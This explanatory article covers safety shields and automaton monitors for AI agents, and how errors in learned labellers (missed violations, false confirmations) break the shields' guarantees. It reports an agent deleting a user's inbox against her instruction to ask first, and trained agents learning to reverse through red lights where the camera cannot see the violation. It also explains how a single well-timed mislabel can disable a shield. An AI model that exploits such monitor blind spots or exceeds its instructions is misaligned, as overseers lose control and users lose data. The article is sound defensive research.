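# Safety shields that rely on learned classifiers: what they guarantee when labels can be wrong

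## What a shield guarantees and why it needs correct labels

A shield is a runtime filter that permits or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. Engineers compute it before the agent runs, from a safety policy and a finite model of the agent's environment, and can then prove that no run the shield allows breaks the policy. The technique comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and can make dangerous mistakes. Researchers now also build shields for agents that run on large language models and act through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like send an email, move money or delete a file.

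The proof assumes that the labels are correct. The computation runs over a small set of symbols, such as "delete" or "payment under the cap", but a real agent issues shell commands and writes emails, and a robot reacts to camera images. These must be translated into symbols. If a neural network does the translation, some of its labels will be wrong, and the proof then holds for a sequence of symbols that does not match what happened.

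### A policy as an automaton

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, described how Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, lost her entire inbox to an agent she had told to pause and ask for confirmation first. The workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent lost her original instruction. A prompt is a poor place for such a rule because the model can lose it, so a shield keeps the rule outside the model.

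In a simple example, an agent tidies a user's files, and each of its steps gets one of three symbols. "Confirm" means the user approves deletion, "delete" means the agent removes a file, and "other" covers everything else, including a request for approval that the user turns down. The policy is that no delete may occur before the first confirm. One approval therefore permits all later deletions, which is laxer than a careful user would want but keeps the example small.

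A policy automaton is a finite-state machine that reads such symbols one by one and enters a bad state when they break the policy. The automaton for the file agent has three states. It starts in "waiting", where "other" changes nothing, "confirm" takes it to "cleared" and "delete" takes it to "bad". It never leaves "cleared" once it gets there. It never leaves "bad" either, since a later approval does not restore a deleted file.

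Rules of this form are safety policies in the technical sense, meaning that a run that breaks one does so at a specific step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Whenever the agent deletes a file, it eventually tells the user" is not a safety policy, because at every step the agent might still tell them.

### Computing the permitted actions

The other input is the finite model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues write as a second automaton. The model can be crude, as long as it allows everything the real environment might do. They pair the states of the two automata and treat the result as a game. At each turn, the environment picks the next observation and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side loses if the policy automaton ever reaches a bad state.

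The algorithm for solving the game starts with all the pairs in which the policy is still intact. On each pass, it removes every pair where the environment has some move after which every available action leads to a bad pair or to one already removed. It stops when a pass removes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many pairs. The remaining pairs form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions that lead back into it.

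The file agent is a simple case, and a one-line rule would work as well as the shield. The agent can always do something other than delete from "waiting", so "waiting" is kept, and so is "cleared". The shield permits "confirm" and "other" in "waiting" and all three symbols in "cleared".

The elimination is useful when an action breaks no rule now but makes a violation unavoidable later. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, and after every switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but six litres may then flow in while none flows out, filling the tank before the valve can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Solving a game with 602 states produces this limit, so nobody has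 to work it out by hand.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which disables forbidden actions before the agent chooses, from a post-shield, which inspects the chosen action and may replace it. Both can be derived from the same solved game. The post-shield is the natural fit for language models, since the agent writes a call and the shield can refuse it and return an explanation. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds both kinds for tool-using agents. While the model is writing, its pre-shield sets to zero the probability of any token that can only lead to a forbidden call.

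Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield may still block most actions if it must exclude the bad state absolutely.

### What classical soundness covers

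Classical soundness means that, whatever the agent proposes, no run consisting only of permitted actions takes the policy automaton into a bad state. This holds because the run starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and the region contains no bad state. At least one permitted action is always available.

That argument holds for any agent, whether well trained, random or malicious, so an operator can swap one model for another without redoing the proof. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give an idea of the practical benefit. They tested customer-service agents on tasks that a written procedure forbids, and measured how often the forbidden action did not happen. With the procedure in the prompt, the rate was 94% for one model and 45% for a weaker one. With automata checking each call, it was 98% for both.

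The guarantee still depends on two premises. The first is that the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count any play in which it does not as a win for the agent's side, so the guarantee does not cover those plays. The second premise concerns labels and is part of the definition of correctness. Alshiekh and colleagues write *f* for the function that maps a real state to its label, and they call a shield correct if every sequence (*f*(s₀), a₀), (*f*(s₁), a₁), … that it lets through satisfies the policy. Correctness is therefore defined over the labels *f*(s) rather than the real states s, a difference that hardly matters for a water tank with a working gauge.

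### The abstraction function and its learned stand-in

The function *f* is generally called the abstraction function. It maps concrete actions or histories to the finite set of symbols over which engineers compute the shield, and the symbol it gives is the true label. For a robot it typically labels states of the world, and for a language-model agent it labels actions or whole transcripts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) maps a transcript (every prompt, call and reply so far) to the truth values of a short list of facts, such as "holds write capability" or "inside a protected directory".

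So *f* is a definition that someone still has to implement. A classifier that implements it is a learned approximation, written f̂ here. The shield acts on f̂'s labels, while the policy concerns *f*'s.

In MENTOR, for example, Anand and colleagues turn procedural manuals, such as a company's travel rules, into a game and solve it much as above. Some tool outputs are free text, so a language model called the labeler maps each of these to one label from a short list, or to none. In their travel example, the labeler reads the result of a distance check and labels the route as 500 km or longer, which keeps flights permitted. Every step after labeling is deterministic. Open-weights models performed poorly at labeling until the team fine-tuned one, while even a small proprietary model did it well enough. The team acknowledges that the labeler adds variability to the shield.

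Xiao and colleagues instead use automata that read only predicates that ordinary code can evaluate, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an approval came earlier, or whether a refund is at most $42. The same trace therefore always gets the same verdict. However, this restriction makes the method miss some unsafe behaviour. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agent behaviour, it caught 87% of the unsafe records, and they describe the ones it missed as "semantic rather than procedural".

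### Exact predicates, fallible judges and two kinds of error

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set cap to any recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes access. Code can check the second and third policies exactly, by adding up amounts and recording whether access has been revoked. The first depends on whether a message contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide.

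Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the written rules of three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary program logic could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). The share is probably lower for a general-purpose agent with a command line, because all three benchmarks concern agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and a language model wrote most of one of the three rule sets. One rule that program logic could not enforce was "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", because someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues note that an engineer could instead block compensation until the user's response is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that rule, but it would also block compensation for users who ask in other words.

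Code can label some of the file agent's events exactly, but others need interpretation. If the software shows a dialog box and the user clicks "approve", code can recognise "confirm" exactly. If the approval is a chat message that reads "fine, but keep the tax folder", something has to interpret it. Similarly, a shell command that runs somebody's clean-up script is harder to label than a call to a tool named delete_file.

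A classifier can miss violations or raise false alarms. A miss is a violating action that the classifier labels as harmless. For example, the agent runs the clean-up script before any approval and the script removes a folder, but the classifier labels the action "other". The shield permits every action with that label, so it fails to prevent the violation. A false alarm is a harmless action that the classifier labels as violating. If the agent renames a folder and the classifier labels the action "delete", the shield blocks legitimate work. The classifier can also mislabel an ordinary message as "confirm", which causes harm only at a later step.

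Ray defines the miss rate as the probability that the judge outputs "no violation" given that there is a violation, and the false-alarm rate as the probability that it outputs "violation" given that there is none. Both rates depend on the distribution of histories and proposed actions as well as on the classifier.

### What a gate can enforce when the labels are right

Ray's first theorem settles how far a shield can go if labelling is no obstacle. Suppose that an oracle supplies the correct yes-or-no answer to each predicate in a fixed list. Call a gate effective if it never lets a violation through and also never touches a run that complies. Then an effective deterministic gate exists for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety policy and an automaton with access to the same answers can recognise the runs that have not yet broken it. (Ray's automata may also store data and keep counters,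 which the daily cap requires, and the theorem sets aside policies that no run at all can satisfy.)

If the policy is a safety policy, the gate can enforce it by following the automaton and refusing any step that the automaton would reject. If it is not a safety policy, there is a violating run whose every initial stretch could still be continued into a compliant run. A gate that never interferes with compliant runs must permit each step of that violating run, and therefore permits the whole violation. For example, such a gate cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." It has to let the payment through, because compliant runs also begin with a payment, and it cannot reverse the payment if no confirmation follows.

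The theorem holds for every stream of proposals, so it shares an advantage of classical soundness, which is that it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. But it guarantees safety only as judged by the oracle's answers. Ray therefore uses "certified" to mean either enforcement on every stream, given correct predicates, or a bound on average risk under explicit statistical assumptions. Ray doesn't claim universal semantic safety in either sense.

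### What probabilistic soundness has to specify

With a learned labeller, "never" has to give way to "with at most a stated probability". Probabilistic soundness is a claim of that kind, and it is easy to leave half of it out. Baheri and Wei offer a good template, although their own uncertainty concerns how the environment responds and they take the predicate values as given. In words, their certificate is: with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, every agent that respects the shield reaches an unsafe state within T steps with probability at most ε. As a formula:

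P_logs [ sup_π P( unsafe within T steps | π ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π ranges over all agents that execute only permitted actions, and "sup" picks out the worst of them.

People quote the probability ε, but it means little without the horizon T, the number of steps over which the claim holds. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which concerns robots that perceive their state imperfectly, gives a lower bound on safety equal to a per-step figure raised to the power T. Over a long enough task, such a bound approaches zero and guarantees almost nothing, even if the robot stays safe in practice.

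The confidence 1 − δ is a second probability, separate from the first. It accounts for the chance that the data used to compute the bound were unrepresentative. The robot paper also separates the two, with one probability over the dataset and another over the run.

Both need a probability distribution. For Baheri and Wei, the outer probability is over possible logs, and the inner one is over the environment's responses and any random choices the agent makes. For a labeller, one must also specify which actions it will be given. Ray's statistical certificate, for instance, assumes that the violating examples used to set the judge's threshold are exchangeable with the violations that occur in deployment, so shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution.

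The "sup" in the formula means that the classical guarantee holds for every agent. With a learned labeller, it may not hold for every agent, because each agent proposes its own mix of actions and the labeller's miss rate depends on that mix.

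## How a labelling error leads to a safety violation

When a classifier supplies the labels during the file agent's run, the policy automaton may reach a different state than it would with the true labels. The state it reaches from the classifier's labels is the tracked state, and the state it would reach from the true labels is the true state. Both start as "waiting". The shield acts on the tracked state and keeps it out of "bad" however poor the classifier is, but whether the user's files are safe depends on the true state.

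### Three errors in the file agent

A miss causes harm immediately. When the classifier labels the unapproved clean-up script "other", the shield lets the script run and the folder is deleted. The tracked state stays "waiting", so the shield still blocks any later deletion that the classifier recognises.

A false confirmation takes longer to cause harm, and the violation can occur at a step the classifier labels correctly. Suppose the agent asks whether it may delete some old invoices, and the user, replying to an earlier question about file names, writes "yes, that looks right". The user hasn't approved a deletion, so the true label is "other". If the classifier outputs "confirm", the tracked state moves to "cleared" while the true state stays in "waiting". Forty steps later, the agent deletes the invoices. The classifier correctly labels this action "delete", but the shield permits it because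 it permits every action in "cleared".

One wrong label disables the shield for the rest of the run, even if every later label is correct, because the automaton never leaves "cleared". Only a genuine approval can make the automaton's state match the true state again, and it must arrive before the agent deletes something to prevent a violation. Counting misses would not reveal this failure. The stray message broke no rule, so mislabelling it is not a miss, and the classifier labelled the deletion correctly.

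A missed confirmation is much less serious. If the user writes "sure, clear them out" and the classifier outputs "other", the true state is "cleared" but the tracked state is still "waiting". The shield then refuses deletions that the user has approved, and the agent has to ask again. Because the user has given approval, the agent can no longer break the policy, even if the classifier makes a second error such as labelling a deletion "other".

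### Which label pairs are harmful

There are six ways to get a label wrong while both states are "waiting":

| True label | Given label | At that step | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | other | The deletion runs: violation | The shield still requires approval |
| delete | confirm | The deletion runs: violation | The shield permits all later deletions |
| other | confirm | A harmless step runs | The shield permits all later deletions, approved or not |
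| other | delete | The shield blocks a harmless step | No effect |
| confirm | other | The approval goes unrecorded | The shield blocks approved deletions |
| confirm | delete | The shield refuses the step, and the approval goes unrecorded | The shield blocks deletions until it records an approval |

The first three errors are harmful, and the others only prevent useful work. After a genuine, correctly labelled approval, none of the six has any effect, because the shield permits everything and the state no longer changes. If the tracked state is "cleared" and the true state is "waiting", the labels also have no effect. This is worse, because every deletion runs without approval, whatever its label. So whether mislabelling a deletion as "other" can destroy data depends on the state.

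The general rule needs four ingredients: the true state *q*, the tracked state *q̂*, the true label ℓ and the given label ℓ̂. The step runs if the shield permits ℓ̂ in *q̂*. If it runs and ℓ takes *q* to "bad", the violation is immediate. If it doesn't, both automata update, and the error is still dangerous if the shield would now permit some sequence of actions that the policy forbids from the new true state. An error that meets neither condition cannot break the policy. (For a shield like the water tank's, which looks ahead, "bad" has to include every state from which a violation is unavoidable.)

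Overall accuracy does not measure how well a shield prevents violations. Suppose a test set has 970 steps whose true label is "other", 20 deletions and 10 approvals. A classifier that labels everything "other" is 97% accurate, but a shield built on it never blocks anything. Another classifier labels every deletion and approval correctly but labels 100 of the harmless steps "delete". It is 90% accurate, and no agent can break the policy under a shield that uses it, though the unnecessary blocks may well frustrate the user into turning the shield off.

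An engineer testing a labeller for the file agent should measure how often it mislabels a deletion and how often it labels a harmless step "confirm", counting only steps taken before any approval. Each rate needs its own limit, because labelling a deletion "other" lets through only that one action, while a false "confirm" lets through every deletion that follows.

### One error at the wrong moment

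Much of the experimental evidence on corrupted states comes from reinforcement learning with reward machines, which are closely related to policy automata. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes labels as input and gives the agent a reward as it completes the stages of a task. The agent also uses the machine's current state as a record of what it has done. In the experiments below, the labels describe events in small simulated worlds, and there is no shield. A wrong label corrupts the reward machine's state in the same way it would corrupt a policy automaton's, but the error affects the agent's choices instead of a shield's filtering.

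In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds with perfect labels until they succeeded every time. During testing, they randomly altered labels by removing one observation or replacing it with another. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find and eat it. Agents succeeded in 98.28% of episodes with 1% of labels altered, and in 61.35% with 30% altered. In SymbolWorld, a sign tells the agent which symbol to fetch and sometimes from which room, and fetching the wrong one ends the episode. Agents there succeeded in 99.91% of episodes with 1% of labels altered, and in 96.58% with 30% altered.

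Most of the altered labels did not cause a failure. At the 1% noise level, a successful CookieWorld episode took about 36 steps and so had roughly a 30% chance of containing at least one altered label, yet fewer than 2% of episodes failed.

In SymbolWorld, noise in the label for the agent's first sight of the sign can send the reward machine to the branch for a different symbol. The agent then pursues the wrong goal to the end, even if every later label is correct. Nodari and Cerutti think the success rate held up partly because random noise seldom affects that one step. An attacker who could choose the step would need to alter only one label, so a high success rate under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attacks on the classifier.

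### Keeping probabilities instead of labels

Classifiers usually output probabilities, and rounding them off seems wasteful. A group at the University of Toronto compared several ways of using these probabilities in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and more fully in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

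The simplest method is thresholding, which treats an event as having happened if the classifier gives it at least a 50% chance. In one test task, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The classifier gives one cell that holds only pyrite a 60% chance of holding gold. Under thresholding, the robot digs there, its reward machine moves to the state for having gold, and it carries the pyrite towards the depot. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the classifier's errors, thresholding worked well when the errors were small but failed as soon as a single cell crossed the 50% threshold.

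In another task, the agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and receives a penalty when it returns home if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so "no violation" is the more likely label whenever the agent can't see the light. Li and colleagues found that agents trained with thresholding often learned to reverse through the intersection, including when the light was red. This is the same error as labelling a deletion "other", except that here training taught the agent to cause it.

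Independent updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine and revises all of them at every step. For the file agent, let *p* be the probability that the state is "cleared" and *c* the classifier's probability that the latest message is an approval. As long as the shield lets no deletion through, the update is

p_new = p_old + (1 − p_old) · c

and after *k* messages with the same *c*, starting from zero, it gives p = 1 − (1 − c)^k. This fixed the traffic-light problem, because the chance of having run a red light stayed in the agent's belief and the agent learned to wait for green.

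Independent updating fails when the classifier's errors are linked over time. In the gold task, the agent gives one cell a 30% chance of holding gold. Its belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But a cell yields gold either on every dig or on none, so the belief should stay at 0.3. Agents trained this way dug repeatedly in the same place. In a third task, a cleaning robot cannot see which chores need doing until it enters the kitchen, and each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. With independent updating, the estimated chance that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)^t after *t* steps outside, which passes 98% within ten steps. The robot learned to wander outside until it believed the kitchen was clean.

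The file agent could fail in this way. Suppose the user's mail program answers every request with the automatic reply "in meetings all day, carry on without me", and the classifier gives that reply a 30% chance of being an approval. If the shield permits deletions once *p* exceeds 95%, nine copies of the reply are enough to permit one, even though the later copies add no information to the first.

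The formula's second fault is that *p* can never go down. Li and colleagues use this to prove that no classifier, however good, can make independent updating give the right belief in every partially observable environment. In their example, the agent has a 50% belief that an event has occurred, and then an observation rules the event out. The belief should fall to zero, but the update keeps the 50% it has already assigned to a state that the machine never leaves. A user's correction, such as "no, I meant the other folder", would also fail to lower *p*.

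Li and colleagues succeeded by modelling the dependence over time. In the gold task, they did this by hand, updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell. For the other tasks, they trained a neural network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it could learn which observations repeat earlier ones and which overturn them. This method performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments, and it predicted the machine's state more accurately than thresholding or independent updating did.

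However, the network works for only one particular machine, so each new policy needs a new network, and training it requires histories with known true states. Li and colleagues used 2,000 simulated episodes per task, and they warn that the network may handle transitions that are rare in the data poorly. These transitions are likely to matter most for a safety policy.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the reward machine from noisy labels instead of assuming that someone supplies it. The method keeps a belief over the machine's states and learns a new machine when the agent produces a run that the current one probably doesn't accept. It performs about as well as methods that use hand-written machines.

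*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the labeller, estimates its true-positive and false-positive rates for each event, and weighs its labels accordingly. It also builds physical preconditions into the machine. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label cannot by itself complete the task. The file agent could easily borrow this idea, because code can check whether the agent has an unanswered request for approval. A shield that ignored "confirm" at all other times would be immune to most stray messages, though not to a misread answer. However, *RM-VLM*'s update treats the labeller's errors at each step as independent, so the effect of a repeated misreading can still build up.

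All of these methods are designed to increase reward, and none bounds the probability of an unsafe run. In a stricter use of the same idea, a shield can track several possible states and permit only actions that are safe in all of them.

### TRAC: a language model labels, logic judges

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier Toronto studies, applies automaton-style monitoring to language-model agents. Its TRAC monitors use a language model to label events and a logical procedure to check the sequence. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks similar temporal rules against an agent's tool calls and gives a deterministic score without a language-model judge. TRAC is also meant for rules that require interpreting text, such as "warmly greet the customer".

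The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy, a technique called progression. The file agent's rule would be "no delete until a confirm, or no delete ever". The label "other" leaves this formula unchanged, "confirm" turns it into "true", and "delete" turns it into "false". The unchanged formula corresponds to "waiting", "true" to "cleared", and "false" to "bad".

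Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that if it reports "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can break it. The theorem assumes that the labelling function never assigns a wrong label or omits a relevant one. Without that assumption, a false "confirm" permanently turns the formula into "true", just as it leaves the shield stuck in "cleared".

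Partly for this reason, Alamdari and colleagues added a version with a reset. After reporting a verdict, the monitor returns to the original formula and continues, so that one wrong label doesn't make the verdict permanent and the monitor can count repeated violations. With the file agent's rule as written above, however, the reset would erase a genuine approval as quickly as a false one, and the monitor would report every approved deletion as a violation. The rule works again if the label records a lasting fact, "the user has approved deletion", instead of the moment of approval. But then the labeller has to remember the approval instead of the automaton.

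An extended version of TRAC can also intervene, which makes it more like a shield. It samples possible continuations up to three steps ahead and acts if a violation looks likely. It may pick the best of five new outputs, add the rule at risk to the prompt, or hand the step to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. In 40 runs per method and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. The method sets no limit on how often violations can still occur.

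The auditing experiments provide more evidence about labels. Alamdari and colleagues ran several language-model agents in three text environments: IPC-Trucks, a logistics puzzle with 20 packages and 27 rules; a TextWorld cooking game with four rules; and a ScienceWorld thermometer task with five. The agents were given the rules but sometimes broke them. The team compared TRAC, using various language models as labellers, with the same models acting as judges, which checked the whole log for violations themselves. Some judges also received worked examples, and others received both the examples and perfect labels for every step.

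The F1 score, measured over 40 runs, combines precision (the share of reported verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true verdicts that the auditor reports). TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and even with a small labelling model it beat the largest models working as judges. Perfect labels did not reliably help the judges, so their errors came at least partly from reasoning about order and timing. Separate tests on artificial logs support this. Smaller models became less accurate at judging whether one event eventually followed another once about ten steps separated the two. Frontier models handled that question well, but their accuracy fell in a similar way on a more complex one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

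The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the ground truth came from running TRAC's own resetting monitor on exact labels that code extracted from the simulator. A judge that interpreted an ambiguous rule differently would lose points for it. But this design also isolates the effect of labelling errors, since TRAC can lose points only when a label is wrong. The F1 score does not distinguish between kinds of labelling error, though, and it treats a missed violation much like a false report.

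Labelling accuracy varied much more by environment than by model:

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues' description of the models as highly effective labellers is fair for two of the environments, but in IPC-Trucks more than a fifth of the labels were wrong, and using a much larger model made no difference. One possible reason is that the labelling prompt is about a single action, while several of the truck rules depend on where the packages already are.

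Even the figures of 98% and 99% are averages over all events and steps, so they don't measure safety. One ScienceWorld rule forbids the agent from putting a substance in a box before measuring the substance's temperature. This rule has the same form as the file agent's rule, with the measurement in place of the approval. A labeller could correctly label every event that involves doors, rooms or looking around and still report a measurement that never happened. The monitor would then accept the agent's putting the substance in the box as compliant.

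## Bounding a classifier's error rate from labelled examples

A classifier can be accurate overall and still miss every violation, as the file agent's test set showed. If 0.5% of an agent's actions break the policy, a classifier that labels every action safe is right 99.5% of the time. An engineer therefore has to bound the miss rate β, the fraction of violations the classifier labels safe, instead of the overall error rate.

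Only violations count towards an estimate of β, so a log of 10,000 actions provides about 50 useful examples. The rate of false "confirm" labels is easier to bound because ordinary messages are plentiful.

### An upper bound for a fixed classifier

The standard way to bound an error rate dates from 1934 and bears the names of the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. An engineer collects *n* violating actions, runs the classifier on them and counts the misses, *k*. The upper bound *u* is the highest miss rate at which a result this good would still have probability δ:

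u = sup { θ : P(S ≤ k) ≥ δ }, where S follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and miss rate θ

If the classifier misses nothing, this simplifies to (1 − *u*)ⁿ = δ, so *u* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and *u* is roughly 3/*n*.

The 95% refers to the draw of the examples. Of all the samples of *n* violations the engineer might have collected, at most 5% would give a bound below the true β.

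The earlier test set for the file agent contained 20 deletions. A classifier that caught all 20 would have an upper bound of 13.9% on β, so it could still miss one deletion in eight. Showing that β is below 1% takes 299 violations with no misses. With one miss, the engineer needs 473 violations, and with two, 628.

Long tasks require much lower miss rates. If a 100-step task is allowed a 2% chance of going wrong, and the engineer divides that budget evenly, each step gets 0.02%. Showing a miss rate that low takes about 15,000 violations with no misses. If violations make up 0.5% of actions, somebody would have to label about three million randomly chosen actions to find that many. Writing violations by hand or provoking them takes less work, but they may differ from the ones the agent would commit in use.

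The bound also assumes that the examples are independent. Three hundred deletions from ten runs of one agent provide far less information than 300 independent examples, because actions within a run resemble each other. The bound also requires the engineer to fix the classifier and its threshold before looking at the examples. Somebody who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best one has 20 chances of a lucky result. A simple correction is to divide δ by 20, which raises the number of examples needed for a 1% rate from 299 to 597.

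### An early shield with a bounded classifier

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses Clopper-Pearson bounds to build a shield for a simulated robot that drives around furnished rooms. The classifier labels states by predicting from a camera image whether the robot could still come to a safe stop. When the predicted risk reaches a threshold, the shield takes over from the learned driving policy and brakes permanently.

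Their safety argument multiplies two probabilities:

P(shielded run is unsafe) ≤ P(unshielded run is unsafe) × P(no alarm | the image shows the first unsafe state)

The inequality holds because a shielded run is identical to an unshielded one until the first alarm. The shielded run can therefore become unsafe only if the unshielded run would have become unsafe and the classifier raised no alarm at its first unsafe state. The second factor is the classifier's miss rate in unsafe runs, estimated from images of the first unsafe state in each.

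Park and colleagues bound both factors, giving each half of δ, and choose the highest threshold that keeps the product of the bounds below the permitted risk. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, that the shielded robot's probability of an unsafe run is at most the permitted risk. They use two-sided intervals, which assign half of each factor's share of δ to a lower limit. At 95% confidence, a two-sided interval needs 368 error-free examples to bound an error rate at 1%, while a one-sided bound needs 299.

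The main experiment used 20,000 calibration runs, with a permitted risk of 10% and a confidence level of 99%. Because the driving policy stayed safe in only about 30% of runs, the classifier could miss at most about one in seven of the dangerous moments. The shielded robot met the safety target but reached its goal less often. Setting the threshold at 0.5 did not meet the safety target. Using plain estimates instead of the bounds worked about as well as the full method but gave no guarantee.

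The result covers one policy in one simulator, and Park and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs and changes in the distribution of images. Within those limits, it is a complete example of a shield with a learned labeller and a stated probability of failure. The work was feasible because a simulator can produce thousands of crashes harmlessly.

### Split conformal prediction

Clopper-Pearson bounds the error rate of a classifier as it stands, whereas conformal prediction adjusts the classifier's output to meet a chosen error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes it as making no assumptions about the model and minimal assumptions about the data. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free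 Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it roughly as follows.

1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the classifier does badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the permitted error rate. Call this score *q̂*.
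4. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were true, and put every label with a score of at most *q̂* into the prediction set.

With 99 examples and α = 5%, the rank is 95. Suppose the 95th score is 0.8. The prediction set then contains every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier assigns a user's message probabilities of 55% for "confirm", 43% for "other" and 2% for "delete", the set is {"confirm", "other"}.

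The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which makes all orderings of the *n* calibration scores and the new case's true score equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It is at most *q̂* exactly when its rank is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ or lower, which has probability ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise coverage.

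If α is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), the required rank is *n* + 1, but there are only *n* scores. The method then sets *q̂* to infinity and puts every label into every set.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's quality, so a poor classifier makes the sets less useful but does not change the coverage the engineer chose. Even with random scores the guarantee holds, although the sets are large and arbitrary.

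### A threshold for each class

Ordinary coverage has the same weakness as accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that always covers the larger group and never covers the smaller one has 90% coverage.

This can easily happen with the file agent's test set, which has 970 ordinary steps, 20 deletions and 10 approvals. At α = 5% the rank is 951 out of 1,000, so the threshold may exclude the true label in 49 examples. Those 49 could include all 20 deletions and all 10 approvals. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports lower coverage for rare classes than for frequent ones in an image dataset whose largest class has 100 times as many examples as its smallest.

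Class-conditional conformal prediction repeats the procedure within each class. The engineer sorts the calibration examples by true label, computes a separate threshold *q̂*(y) for each label *y*, and puts *y* into the set when its score is at most *q̂*(y). The guarantee becomes

P( Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y ) ≥ 1 − α for every label y

A shield that refuses every step whose set contains "delete" would then let through at most 5% of deletions, on average over calibration sets.

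Each class's threshold now has to be computed from that class's examples alone. For the 20 deletions, the rank at α = 5% is 20, so the threshold is the worst score of any deletion in the sample. For the 10 approvals, the rank would be 11, but there are only 10 scores. As *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes, a class with fewer than 1/α − 1 examples gets an infinite threshold, which puts its label into every set. At α = 5%, a class needs at least 19 examples to get a finite threshold.

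Several newer methods try to work with fewer labelled examples. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes with similar score distributions and computes one threshold per group. Its guarantee holds on average over each group, but it holds for an individual class only if the grouping is right. For classes too rare to group, the method uses a threshold computed from all the calibration data.

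In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) used photographs of up to 8,142 kinds of plants and animals and found that existing methods gave either small prediction sets that covered rare classes poorly or very large sets with good coverage. One of their remedies sets each class's threshold between the pooled threshold and the class's own, and another changes the score to favour rare labels. Both guarantee coverage only for all classes pooled together, not for each class separately.

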